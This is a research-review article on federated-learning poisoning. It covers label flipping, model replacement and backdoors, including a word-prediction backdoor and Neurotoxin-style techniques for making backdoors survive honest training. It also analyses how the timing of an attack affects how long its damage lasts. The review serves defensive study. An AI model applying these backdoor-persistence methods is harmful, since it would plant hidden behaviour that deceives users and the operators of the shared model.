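# The timing of poisoning attacks in federated learning, and why late poisoning outlasts early poisoning

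## How federated training can be poisoned, and what it means for poisoning to last

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the altered copy. A server combines the copies into a new shared model and sends that out for further training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, because what people type and photograph is good training material for a predictive keyboard or an image classifier, but much of it is too private to collect in a data centre. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that hospitals with separate stores of medical images face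 a similar problem.

The server receives model updates from the clients but not their training data, so it cannot check that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat. An attacker who controls a few clients can use this to degrade the shared model or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. Researchers call both poisoning. Training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and the attacker may take part in only some of them, while honest clients keep training the model in the rest. Several experiments suggest that poisoning in late rounds has a more lasting effect than poisoning in early ones. How far this holds depends on what counts as lasting, and on whether the early and late attacks in those experiments were otherwise alike.

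### One round of training

At the start of round t the server holds the global model, w(t), which is a long list of numbers called parameters. It picks a random set S of clients, often a tenth of them, and sends each one the global model. Client k then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the errors on that batch, moves all of them a small step, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through its data it has a local model, w_k(t+1), which it sends back. The server then takes a weighted average:

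w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / m) · w_k(t+1), summed over the clients k in S

Here n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds, and m is the total held by the clients in S. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. Early versions of *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* mistakenly summed over every client instead of the selected ones, which an erratum in the paper corrects.

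Some researchers who study attacks don't weight clients by dataset size. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for comparing attacks and defences, gives every selected client equal weight, because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. It also reports that some groups test the weighted rule and others the unweighted one under the same name.

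Averaging reduces the effect of a single malicious client. For example, a round has ten clients, each holding 500 examples, and one parameter starts at 0.50. Nine honest clients return 0.52, and the malicious client returns 0.10. The new value is (9 × 0.52 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.478. The malicious client lowered its own copy of the parameter by 0.40, but averaging cut that change to 0.04, and the honest clients' increases offset nearly half of it. If the malicious client had claimed 4,500 examples under the weighted rule, its weight would have been one half and the new value would have been 0.31.

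Training can take many rounds, and progress slows along the way. When McMahan and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, FedAvg needed 280 rounds to reach 80% accuracy, 630 to reach 82% and 2,000 to reach 85%. A model is near convergence when it changes little from one round to the next. In such a run, an attack at round 1,900 therefore reaches a model that is near convergence, whereas at round 100 the model is still changing quickly.

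### The kinds of poisoning and how to measure them

Some attackers use untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower the model's accuracy on everything. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a denial-of-service attack. The benchmark study *SoK* (2025) lists simple versions, such as adding random noise to an update or pushing the model in the wrong direction. The natural way to measure the damage is to compare the model's overall test accuracy with that of a model trained the same way without an attack.

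Label flipping is narrower. The malicious clients relabel every training example of one class, the source class, as another: every dog becomes a cat, and the pictures themselves stay as they were. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of damage. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, flipped dogs to cats on CIFAR-10 and found that when 40% of the clients were malicious the final model recognised no dogs at all, yet its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures, so even their complete loss hardly shows in the total. The better measure is source-class recall, the share of source-class test examples that the model still labels correctly:

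recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A backdoor is a still narrower attack, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, and then gives the output the attacker picked. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds while still labelling other cars correctly, and made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a chosen word. The trigger can be a natural feature, like the colour of a car, or a pattern of pixels the attacker adds to the image.

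Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy. This is the fraction of tested inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's output. Researchers also report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor that badly reduced it would soon be noticed.

Even a failed attack can have a success rate above zero. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor using poisoned data alone, the success rate stayed at 10%. The attack had failed completely, because the backdoor was meant to make the model answer "bird" and a tenth of the test pictures were already birds. This baseline can be higher on a task with only two possible answers, so a success rate of 25% means little without knowing how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake.

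The other is the choice of test inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested on altered versions of three pictures kept out of the attacker's training data. Dao and colleagues note that a well-known later study, discussed below, trained and tested its backdoor on the same data, which can make a backdoor look stronger than it would on new inputs.

Attackers also differ in what they can tamper with. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and lets the client's software run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training itself or alters the update before submitting it. The two differ little from the server's side, because poisoned data reach it only as a changed update. Wei and colleagues note that researchers therefore regard model poisoning as the broader category. Many attacks combine the two.

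The difference in strength can be very large. If the malicious client in the example above multiplies its change by ten before sending it, it returns 0.50 − 4.00 = −3.50, and the average becomes 0.118, close to the 0.10 that the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. On their image task, one malicious client using it brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round, while poisoned data alone achieved nothing in one round. With repeated attacks, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by model replacement as one with 20% did by poisoning data.

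Studies disagree about how serious a threat poisoned data is. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports the argument that averaging can dilute flipped labels until the attack is largely ineffective. But Tolpegin and colleagues measured losses of about six percentage points in source-class recall on CIFAR-10 when a tenth of the clients were malicious. The number of clients in each round probably explains part of the disagreement. Tolpegin and colleagues selected five clients a round, so one malicious client made up a fifth of the average. In the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which used 100 clients a round, it made up a hundredth, and poisoned data became much less effective as rounds grew larger. An attack that has little effect in one set-up can do real harm in another, and a result about timing from one may not hold in the other.

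### Three meanings of lasting

When people say that an attack "lasts", they may mean that it still affects the model at release, that its effect persists after the attacker leaves, or that it permanently lowers accuracy. An attack can last in one of these senses without lasting in the others.

The effect at release is the gap between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one when someone starts using the model. If training stops after R rounds, only the gap at round R counts. For label flipping, the gap is the difference in source-class recall, and for a backdoor, it is the difference in attack success rate.

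Lifespan concerns what happens once the attacker has gone and only honest clients contribute. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, proposed the measure so that they could compare backdoors planted by different methods. Count the rounds t from the first one without the attacker. Let θ_t be the global model at that round, D̂ the poisoned dataset, α the function that measures the model's accuracy on it (in other words, the attack success rate), and κ a threshold, which they set at 50%. The lifespan is then

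l = max { t : α(θ_t, D̂) > κ }

In their experiments, a baseline backdoor in a word-prediction model fell below 50% after 11 clean rounds and reached zero after 24. A backdoor planted with their own method, which concentrates on parameters that honest clients seldom change, stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

Zhang and colleagues describe the lifespan in words as the first round in which accuracy drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which accuracy is above it. The two differ by only one round if the backdoor fades steadily, but can differ by many if it dips and recovers. For example, if the success rate over six clean rounds is 80, 45, 70, 60, 40 and 30%, the lifespan is 2 by the verbal definition and 4 by the formula. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed such dips in their image backdoors, whose success rate dropped just after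 the attack and then climbed again under honest training.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting rounds until the success rate falls below a threshold and stays there, with thresholds of 50, 40, 30, 25 and 20%. Its backdoor made a surveillance system treat crimes and other anomalies in dim light as normal. Continuous poisoning reached a higher peak success rate, averaging 77.1% under FedAvg, against 56.7% for occasional poisoning. But when the malicious update could change only 5% of the model's parameters, the smallest of the five shares tested, the occasional attack took 250 rounds under FedAvg to settle below 25%, while the continuous one took 53. The occasional attack's peak was so close to the usual 50% threshold that it had little room to fall before crossing it. A ranking of attacks by lifespan can therefore depend on the threshold chosen.

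A backdoor's measured lifespan can also depend on when the experiment ends. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor planted between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 whose success rate was still above 90% when the experiment ended at round 3,000. It lasted at least 900 rounds, but that run can't establish how much longer it would have lasted. Dao and colleagues follow each attack for 300 clean rounds, so any backdoor that survives all of them gets the same minimum lifespan, however durable it is.

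The third meaning is permanent loss, in which poisoning prevents the model from ever reaching the accuracy it would otherwise have reached, even with unlimited further training by honest clients. To find such a loss, a researcher has to continue both the poisoned and the unpoisoned run until neither improves any further, because a model that is only learning more slowly will look damaged if the two are compared too soon. The backdoor or the flipped labels may be gone by then. Poisoning could in principle cause permanent loss if it fell in a critical learning period, an early stage of training in which a deficit lowers final accuracy no matter how long training continues.

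Two thought experiments show how much turns on the choice of meaning.

In the first case, the attacker acts only in the last round. No clean round follows to test whether the attack lasts, and one more round of honest training might have undone it, but the released model is still damaged. Results from Tolpegin and colleagues come close to this case. In runs where malicious clients could take part from round 75 onwards, they compared final models by whether any malicious clients took part in the last round. When at least one did, source-class recall was on average 12.08 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The earlier rounds in both groups could also include malicious clients, so the comparison isolates the effect of the last round only roughly. Still, gaps this large suggest that an attack can do harm without lasting.

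In the second thought experiment, training never stops. There is no last round to aim for, and even a late attack is followed by unlimited clean training once the attacker leaves. The effect at release no longer has a fixed meaning, so the important measure is lifespan, the number of rounds during which people are using a corrupted model. Real deployments can resemble this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that clients keep updating federated models throughout deployment, and that someone may start using a model before it has converged if it is already good enough. They therefore count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even a single round.

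Many real systems probably fall between these extremes, with training that continues and new versions that go out to users periodically. Suppose a version goes out every 100 rounds and a one-off attack comes at a random point between releases. A backdoor that stays above the threshold for 11 clean rounds, like the baseline of Zhang and colleagues, then has about an 11% chance of lasting until the next release, and one that stays above it for 67 rounds has about a 67% chance. A longer lifespan therefore makes a backdoor more likely to reach users, but an attacker who knew the release date could attack just before it and would not need a long lifespan.

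### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of whether late poisoning outlasts early poisoning should compare two attacks that differ only in timing. At a minimum, both should have the same length of attack window (the rounds in which malicious clients may take part), the same number of malicious updates, and the same number of clean rounds between the end of the attack and the measurement.

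When the server picks clients at random, two attack windows of equal length can contain different numbers of malicious updates. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of Dao and colleagues, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 per round. Each round in the window therefore includes one malicious client on average, but about a third of the rounds will include none. Researchers can average over many runs to deal with this variation, or they can fix the schedule in advance. Zhang and colleagues fixed the schedule by placing exactly one malicious client in every attacked round and setting the number of such rounds.

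The best-known comparisons of early and late label flipping do not meet these conditions. Both trained for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Rounds in the attack window | Clean rounds before the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, early | about 75 | about 125 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, late | about 125 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, early | 120 | 80 |
| Wei and colleagues, late | 60 | 0 |

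In the experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, the late attacker had more rounds in which to attack than the early attacker, including the final ones. Wei and colleagues gave the late attacker fewer rounds, so a longer attack cannot explain a greater effect from late poisoning in their experiment. In both cases, honest clients had many rounds to repair the early damage and none to repair the late damage. The results are therefore good evidence about the model at release, but much weaker evidence about whether a poisoned update is harder to remove when it arrives late.

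The mismatch is different in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), which varied the start of poisoning from round 1 to round 450 but always continued it to the end of training. None of the attacks was followed by clean rounds, so they did not differ in that respect, but those that started later had fewer poisoned rounds. The backdoor took hold well when poisoning began at round 100 and less well for some later starts, which the paper attributes to too little time. The experiment did not measure what remains of the backdoor after poisoning stops, so its results do not conflict with the claim that late poisoning lasts longer.

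Comparing early and late attacks after the same number of clean rounds means measuring the models at different stages of training. If one attack runs in rounds 1 to 50, another runs in rounds 151 to 200, and each is followed by 50 clean rounds, the measurements fall at rounds 100 and 250. The model at round 250 would be better even if nobody had attacked either, so each poisoned model needs to be compared with an otherwise identical unpoisoned model from the same round. Any remaining difference then reflects the stage at which the poisoning happened. If the researcher instead fixes the release date and lets the number of clean rounds vary, the result combines the stage of training with the time left for repair. This result is more useful to somebody about to release a model, but it cannot show which of the two factors caused the difference.

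Backdoor experiments come closer to a matched design. Dao and colleagues use the same 300-round attack window and the same 300 clean rounds for every attack, but the attacks always begin after the model has converged, so their standard protocol has no early attack to compare with the late one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same word-prediction backdoor at different rounds and tracked how long it survived each time.

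## Experiments that poison only early or only late rounds

The claim that late poisoning does more lasting harm comes mainly from label-flipping experiments, which are less closely matched than the backdoor experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The usual source is Tolpegin and colleagues, who tested timing as part of a broader study because attackers can have some choice about when to take part. For example, Google's keyboard app trains only on phones that are plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest clients are missing during the day, but an attacker can keep devices charged and connected.

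### Poisoning before and after round 75

Tolpegin and colleagues trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients in each case. They divided the training images at random, so each client held 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 1,200 from Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes about equally common. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each of the five trained for one pass through its data, and the server took a plain average of their models.

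Five of the 50 clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The experiments covered three pairs of classes on each dataset, some that an unpoisoned model often confuses and some that it rarely does. The unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model mistook 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs for cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 images of aeroplanes for birds.

In one set of runs, the malicious clients could take part only before round 75, and in the other, only from round 75 on. The researchers chose that point because both models were improving more slowly by then.

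Source-class recall fell visibly during the early attack, then recovered soon after round 75 and finished at roughly the level of an unpoisoned model. A few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer than usual to converge, but they also reached normal accuracy and recall.

The late attack made recall swing sharply from one round to the next. In the plotted CIFAR-10 example, recall finished about 10 percentage points below the unpoisoned model's.

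The late attacker had a longer window and so submitted more poisoned updates. Five of the 50 clients were malicious and five clients took part in each round, so a round included 0.5 malicious clients on average. That gave the early attacker about 37 poisoned updates and the late attacker about 63. Honest clients also had no chance to repair the late damage, and the late runs provide some evidence of how much that mattered.

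### How much depends on the last round

That evidence is the last-round comparison mentioned earlier, whose average gaps of 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 on Fashion-MNIST conceal a wide range:

| Relabelling | Final recall, malicious client in last round | Final recall, only honest clients in last round | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane as bird | 73.90% | 82.45% | 8.55 |
| Automobile as truck | 77.30% | 89.40% | 12.10 |
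| Dog as cat | 57.50% | 73.10% | 15.60 |
| Trouser as dress | 84.32% | 96.25% | 11.93 |
| Coat as shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% | 38.10 |
| Shirt as T-shirt | 49.80% | 73.15% | 23.35 |

If the server picks clients uniformly at random, the chance that all five in a given round are honest is

(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × (42/47) × (41/46) ≈ 0.577

A malicious client therefore takes part in the last round about 42% of the time. The other 58% of runs end on a clean round, and the same attacker with the same attack window does much less damage to the released model. The amount of damage depends partly on a draw that the attacker doesn't control.

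Multiplying the chance by the gap gives a rough estimate of how much of the damage comes from the last round. On CIFAR-10, 0.42 × 12.08 is about 5.1 points. When Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious clients take part throughout training, recall fell by about 6.2 points on average, so most of the harm from a 200-round attack could have come from its final round. The estimate is less accurate on Fashion-MNIST, where it gives 10.4 points but the measured loss from a full-length attack averaged only 7.0. The researchers ran each setting only ten times, and if they divided those runs by what happened in round 200, some of the averages in the table may rest on about four runs.

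The second-to-last round can matter too. Tolpegin and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the number of malicious clients in the last few rounds. The chance that at least one malicious client appears in the final three rounds is about 81%.

### Late label flipping also faded quickly

Tolpegin and colleagues write that late poisoning has "limited longevity". Source-class recall dropped dramatically when a round included many malicious clients, but it returned to normal levels once the server selected fewer of them, even in the very next round.

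The experiment compared consecutive rounds from round 75 onwards. Recall could fall by 40 or even 60 percentage points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and could rise by as much when it had three or four fewer. A single round of mostly honest training could therefore undo most of a very large drop, at a stage when the model was improving slowly.

This is some evidence against the idea that late poisoning is harder to erase. If honest training repaired much less damage late in the run, recall should have climbed back gradually. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because the paper gives no matching round-by-round measurement for the early attack. It describes recovery as quick in both cases, but the speeds could still differ moderately. Long clean stretches were also rare in the late runs, since uniform selection picks a malicious client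 every 2.4 rounds on average. These runs could therefore reveal a fast rebound, but not a small effect that took dozens of clean rounds to disappear.

The attacker can do more damage by making malicious clients available more often than honest ones. Tolpegin and colleagues varied the probability that each of the five places in a round went to a malicious client, from 0.6 to 0.9, again starting at round 75. With five malicious clients in total, a probability of 0.6 puts an average of three in each round, and 0.9 puts in four and a half. Source-class recall could then fall by more than 20 points, and it fell most at 0.9. When fewer than a tenth of the clients were malicious, greater availability made little difference, because there were too few of them to fill the places.

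High availability also makes it very unlikely that the last round will include only honest clients. If each of the five places has a 0.6 probability of going to a malicious client, the chance that all five go to honest clients is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. But the researchers averaged recall over the 125 rounds of the attack, so the 20-point losses measure harm during the attack and give little indication of how long it would have lasted afterwards.

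Later summaries often omit the point about longevity. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) reports that poisons injected late are "significantly more effective" than those injected early. That is a fair description of the final models, but a reader could easily take it to mean that each late update does more harm or survives longer, neither of which Tolpegin and colleagues established.

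There is some evidence that early poisoning can do more immediate damage than late poisoning. *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack in which two malicious clients, training alongside four honest ones on CIFAR-10, altered selected neurons in their local models. With one method of selecting the neurons, the attack was more effective early in training than after the model had learned its main features. However, this was model poisoning, and its effect was measured only during the attack. Late attacks could still leave more damage in the released model if honest clients have less time to repair it.

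Label flipping doesn't always do much harm to a model that has already learned its task, either. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested it during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The malicious clients relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. Even when three of them held 64.3% of all the circle pictures, the model mistook only 12.6% of the test circles (63 of 500) for donuts after 50 rounds of FedAvg. Attacks that relabelled a smaller share had little effect. Evidently, the amount of correctly labelled data that honest clients hold can matter as much as the timing.

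### A shorter late attack and a slower recovery

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with different attack windows. Malicious clients attacked one class, automobiles, in either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 rounds. A tenth of all clients were malicious, but they supplied 60 to 90% of the updates that reached the server. After the early attack, honest training corrected the damage. The late attack left the final model worse at recognizing automobiles than the early attack did, even though it lasted half as long and, for the same malicious share of updates, involved about half as many poisoned updates.

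The experiment isn't an independent replication, though. Ling Liu of the Georgia Institute of Technology co-wrote both studies and supervised the doctoral thesis that the results come from, Wei's *Adversarial Resilient and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2022). The thesis has a section called "Attack Timing is Everything".

Wei and colleagues also found that the effects of poisoning in later rounds could persist for 30 to 50 rounds, and they judged the repairing power of honest clients to be "not very strong". This persistence is enough to explain the difference between their two attacks, even if the stage of training had no effect. The early attack ended at round 120. If its effects had lasted that long, they would have disappeared between rounds 150 and 170, well before the final model at round 200. The late attack continued to round 200, which left no time for repair.

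The researchers would have needed a matching figure for the early attack to show that late poisoning is also harder to erase. If the early attack's effects had lasted only ten rounds, for example, under the same availability and after the same number of poisoned rounds, that would be good evidence that the stage of training matters. They report only that later clean training corrected the early damage, not how many rounds this took. Their explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else. Forgetting could explain why clean training removes poisoning at all, but it doesn't by itself imply that the removal is slower near the end of training.

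A persistence of 30 to 50 rounds seems hard to reconcile with the recovery that Tolpegin and colleagues saw within a round or so. The amount of poisoning may explain part of the difference. An average of one update in ten was malicious in their basic timing experiment, against six to nine in ten for Wei and colleagues. But it can't explain all of it, because recall also rebounded quickly in Tolpegin and colleagues' runs with high availability. Those runs probably produced most of the very large swings between consecutive rounds, since under uniform selection a round has only about a 0.5% chance of including three or more malicious clients.

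The two studies may also have measured different things. Suppose recall drops by 65 points, regains 60 in the next round, and takes many more rounds to regain the last five. The rebound measured by Tolpegin and colleagues would capture the 60-point recovery, while a count of rounds until the effect disappeared would also include the slow recovery of the last five points. Wei and colleagues don't say how low recall must be for them to consider the poisoning still effective, so it's hard to know how serious the damage was 30 rounds later.

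Another possible reason is the server learning rate, which controls how far the global model moves towards the average of the clients' models in each round. At a rate of 1, the server adopts the average, as Tolpegin and colleagues did, while at 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made a backdoor take hold faster during the attack and disappear faster afterwards, while a rate of 0.1 slowed both. They tested a backdoor, not flipped labels, and Wei and colleagues do not state the rate behind their timing results. Still, the finding means that recovery may take a different number of rounds in different systems, even when the attacks are identical.

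### Attacks in the middle and at the end of a ten-round run

The third comparison comes from *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025). The paper trained eight kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. Training took ten rounds, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. These clients attacked in all ten rounds, only the middle three or only the last three.

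The middle and late windows were therefore equally long. Every client trained in every round, so the two attacks also contained the same number of malicious updates and did not depend on random client selection. The remaining difference was that three or four clean rounds followed the middle attack and none followed the late one. Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that attacks in earlier rounds do not have a strong effect, but the earliest partial attack they tested began around the middle of training.

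They used a cruder form of label flipping than the other two studies. Malicious clients raised each label by one, so that a three became a four, and a nine became a zero. This lowers accuracy in general rather than making the model mistake one particular class for another. In a second, stronger attack, malicious clients pushed the global model towards a randomly initialised model that could only guess, and magnified the change before sending it. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, of the six kinds of model tested against both attacks.

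| Model | No attack | Labels, middle | Labels, last | Model poisoning, middle | Model poisoning, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 45.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.6 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| Convolutional network | 94.5 | 93.9 | 75.6 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Recurrent network | 92.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
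| LSTM | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 8.9 | 15.3 |

The first two are simple linear models, and the other four are neural networks. The recurrent network and the LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, process each picture as a sequence of rows.

With flipped labels, the convolutional network's results fit the usual claim best. It lost less than a point from the middle attack and 19 points from the late one. Logistic regression showed a similar pattern. The recurrent network and the LSTM lost little from either attack, so timing made little difference for them.

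With model poisoning, by contrast, the convolutional network, the recurrent network and the LSTM ended close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing, whichever three rounds the attacker chose. The LSTM did worse after the middle attack than after the late one, but both results are so poor that the order probably means little. Three or four clean rounds were evidently too few for these networks to recover. They did help the multilayer perceptron, which finished 13 points higher after the middle attack than after the late one.

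In the extreme case of the support vector classifier, final accuracy after either kind of middle attack matched that of the unpoisoned model to four decimal places. Training this classifier means finding the boundary that best separates the classes, and that problem has one best solution for a given set of data. Honest clients that solve it fully will probably reach the same solution wherever they start, which would remove any effect of earlier poisoning. For such a model, the timing of an attack matters only in whether an attacker takes part at the very end.

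Any single number in these results may be unreliable, because Mapakshi and colleagues report no variation between repeated runs. The convolutional network finished at 88.1% when malicious clients flipped labels in all ten rounds, but at 75.6% when they did so only in the last three, even though the longer attack included those same three rounds. Poisoning may do more harm when it starts suddenly after a model has trained only on clean updates, but an unlucky run could have produced the same result.

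### Tree ensembles, in which clean training overwrites nothing

The study's other two models, a random forest and XGBoost, are an unusual test of the forgetting explanation. Both combine many decision trees, each of which classifies a picture by a series of yes-or-no questions. They have no shared list of parameters for the server to average, so Mapakshi and colleagues used federated bagging. In every round the clients grow new trees, and the server adds all of them to the global model. By their formula, M clients and R rounds give M × R trees.

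Fifty clients training for ten rounds produce 500 trees. If a quarter of the clients are malicious and attack for three rounds, they contribute about 7.5% of the trees, whether they attack in the middle or at the end. Clean rounds add honest trees without removing or altering the poisoned ones, so the catastrophic forgetting that occurs in neural networks cannot happen here. If each tree had an equal vote and did not depend on the others, the middle and late attacks should do about the same damage.

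Mapakshi and colleagues subjected these models to label flipping and to another attack, in which malicious clients generated synthetic pictures of digits missing from their own data and gave them wrong labels. The final accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model and attack | No attack | All ten rounds | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, flipped labels | 77.7 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
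| XGBoost, flipped labels | 85.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 74.0 |
| Random forest, synthetic digits | 77.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| XGBoost, synthetic digits | 85.3 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |

In three of the four cases the late attack did more harm than the middle one, and something other than forgetting must be responsible. XGBoost grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Plausibly, honest clients could add trees after a middle attack that partly cancel the influence of the poisoned ones, even though the poisoned trees remain in the model. After a late attack they have no opportunity to do so. The same may apply to the random forest, which the researchers built with the XGBoost software by limiting it to a single step of this process per round.

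This mechanism doesn't explain all the results in the table. With synthetic digits, the random forest performed best after the late attack, contrary to the usual claim. In the other three cases, poisoning all ten rounds did less damage than poisoning only the last three, even though it added more than three times as many poisoned trees to the model.

In the synthetic-digit experiment, each client held only seven of the ten digits, but the unpoisoned accuracies that Mapakshi and colleagues give for comparison are identical to those for the other attacks. If those figures come from clients that held all ten digits, the missing digits may have caused some of the apparent damage. Repeating each attack several times and adding an unpoisoned run on the same uneven data would show whether timing really affects the tree models.

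## How clean rounds erase earlier poisoning

In a neural network, honest clients keep changing the same parameters that malicious clients changed, so clean rounds can overwrite poisoning, which is impossible when the server only adds trees. Bagdasaryan et al. and Wei et al. both attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers first described in small networks in the 1980s. The explanation is broadly right, but it fits backdoors better than flipped labels.

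### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

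French traces catastrophic forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also let the network generalise. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) similarly defines it as what happens when a network learns task A and then task B, and training on B changes the weights that mattered for A. Forgetting does not occur if the training data mix examples of both tasks, because the weights can adjust to both at once.

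Bagdasaryan and colleagues treat a backdoor attack as learning two tasks. The global model learns its main task in ordinary training and the backdoor only in rounds when the server selects the attacker. The model is much less likely to forget the main task, because honest clients usually take part in the poisoned rounds too and keep supplying examples of it. Once the attacker leaves, nobody supplies examples of the backdoor. Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to flipped labels, treating the poisoned rounds as the first task and the clean rounds as the second.

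A network with a low score may still retain some of what it learned. French reports that networks that failed every test of old material could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases in which they could not. Similarly, part of an attacker's change may remain after the attack success rate has fallen to zero, in which case a returning attacker might need fewer rounds than before.

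### A model of displacement and repair

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a single weight to explain why backdoors vanish. Suppose the attacker's model differs from the global model only in this weight, which the attacker raises to some positive value in one round and then leaves. If the best model for the honest data uses this weight, honest clients may push it back down in any later round, so the chance that the attacker's change has survived falls with each round. If the chance of reversal were a constant 5% per round, for example, the change would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 clean rounds and a 5% chance of surviving 60.

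Honest clients' local training begins to erase the poisoning. In a clean round, every client starts from the same poisoned global model, so if none of them changed a poisoned weight, averaging would leave it exactly where the attacker had put it.

Most attacks change many weights slightly, and honest training reverses those changes bit by bit. A simple model can describe this. Let d be the displacement, meaning the gap between the poisoned global model and the model that the same training would have produced without an attack. For a single weight, suppose that the honest clients' error grows with the square of the distance from the best value. Each round of training then closes a fixed share, c, of the remaining distance to that value. The poisoned model and its unpoisoned counterpart approach the same value at the same rate, so the gap between them also shrinks by the share c:

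clean round: d becomes (1 − c)d

In a poisoned round, the malicious clients pull the weight towards a different value. Let D be the displacement that permanent poisoning would eventually produce. Then

poisoned round: d becomes (1 − c)d + cD

D depends on the share of clients that are malicious and how far the value they pull towards is from the honest one. If a tenth of the clients in every round pull towards a value 1.0 away from the honest one, and all clients do the same amount of training, D is 0.1.

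Starting from an unpoisoned model, p poisoned rounds and then q clean rounds leave

d = D × [1 − (1 − c)^p] × (1 − c)^q

The bracketed term is the share of D that builds up during the attack, and the last factor is the fraction of that buildup that remains after the clean rounds.

With c = 0.05, an attack in rounds 1 to 75 of a 200-round run builds up about 98% of D, and the 125 clean rounds that follow reduce this to about 0.2% of D. An attack in the last 125 rounds builds up about 99.8%, all of which remains at the end. The two attacks had displaced the model almost equally when they stopped, so nearly all of the final difference comes from the clean rounds.

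The value 0.05 is only an illustration. The next table gives the final displacement, as a percentage of D, for three values of c and the attack windows that Tolpegin et al. and Wei et al. used.

| c | Rounds 1–75 | Last 125 rounds | First 120 rounds | Last 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16.7 | 46.6 | 30.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 71.5 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 1.6 | 95.4 |

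The model reproduces Wei and colleagues' finding that the late attack did more damage only if c, the amount of poisoning that honest training erases per round, is above roughly 0.0065. Below that, the early attack does more damage because its 60 extra rounds of poisoning outweigh the repair that follows.

This model explains only the effect of recency, because c is constant throughout training. At c = 0.05, the matched attacks considered earlier, in rounds 1 to 50 and rounds 151 to 200, would each leave 7.1% of D after 50 clean rounds. Late poisoning would be harder to erase only if c fell during training.

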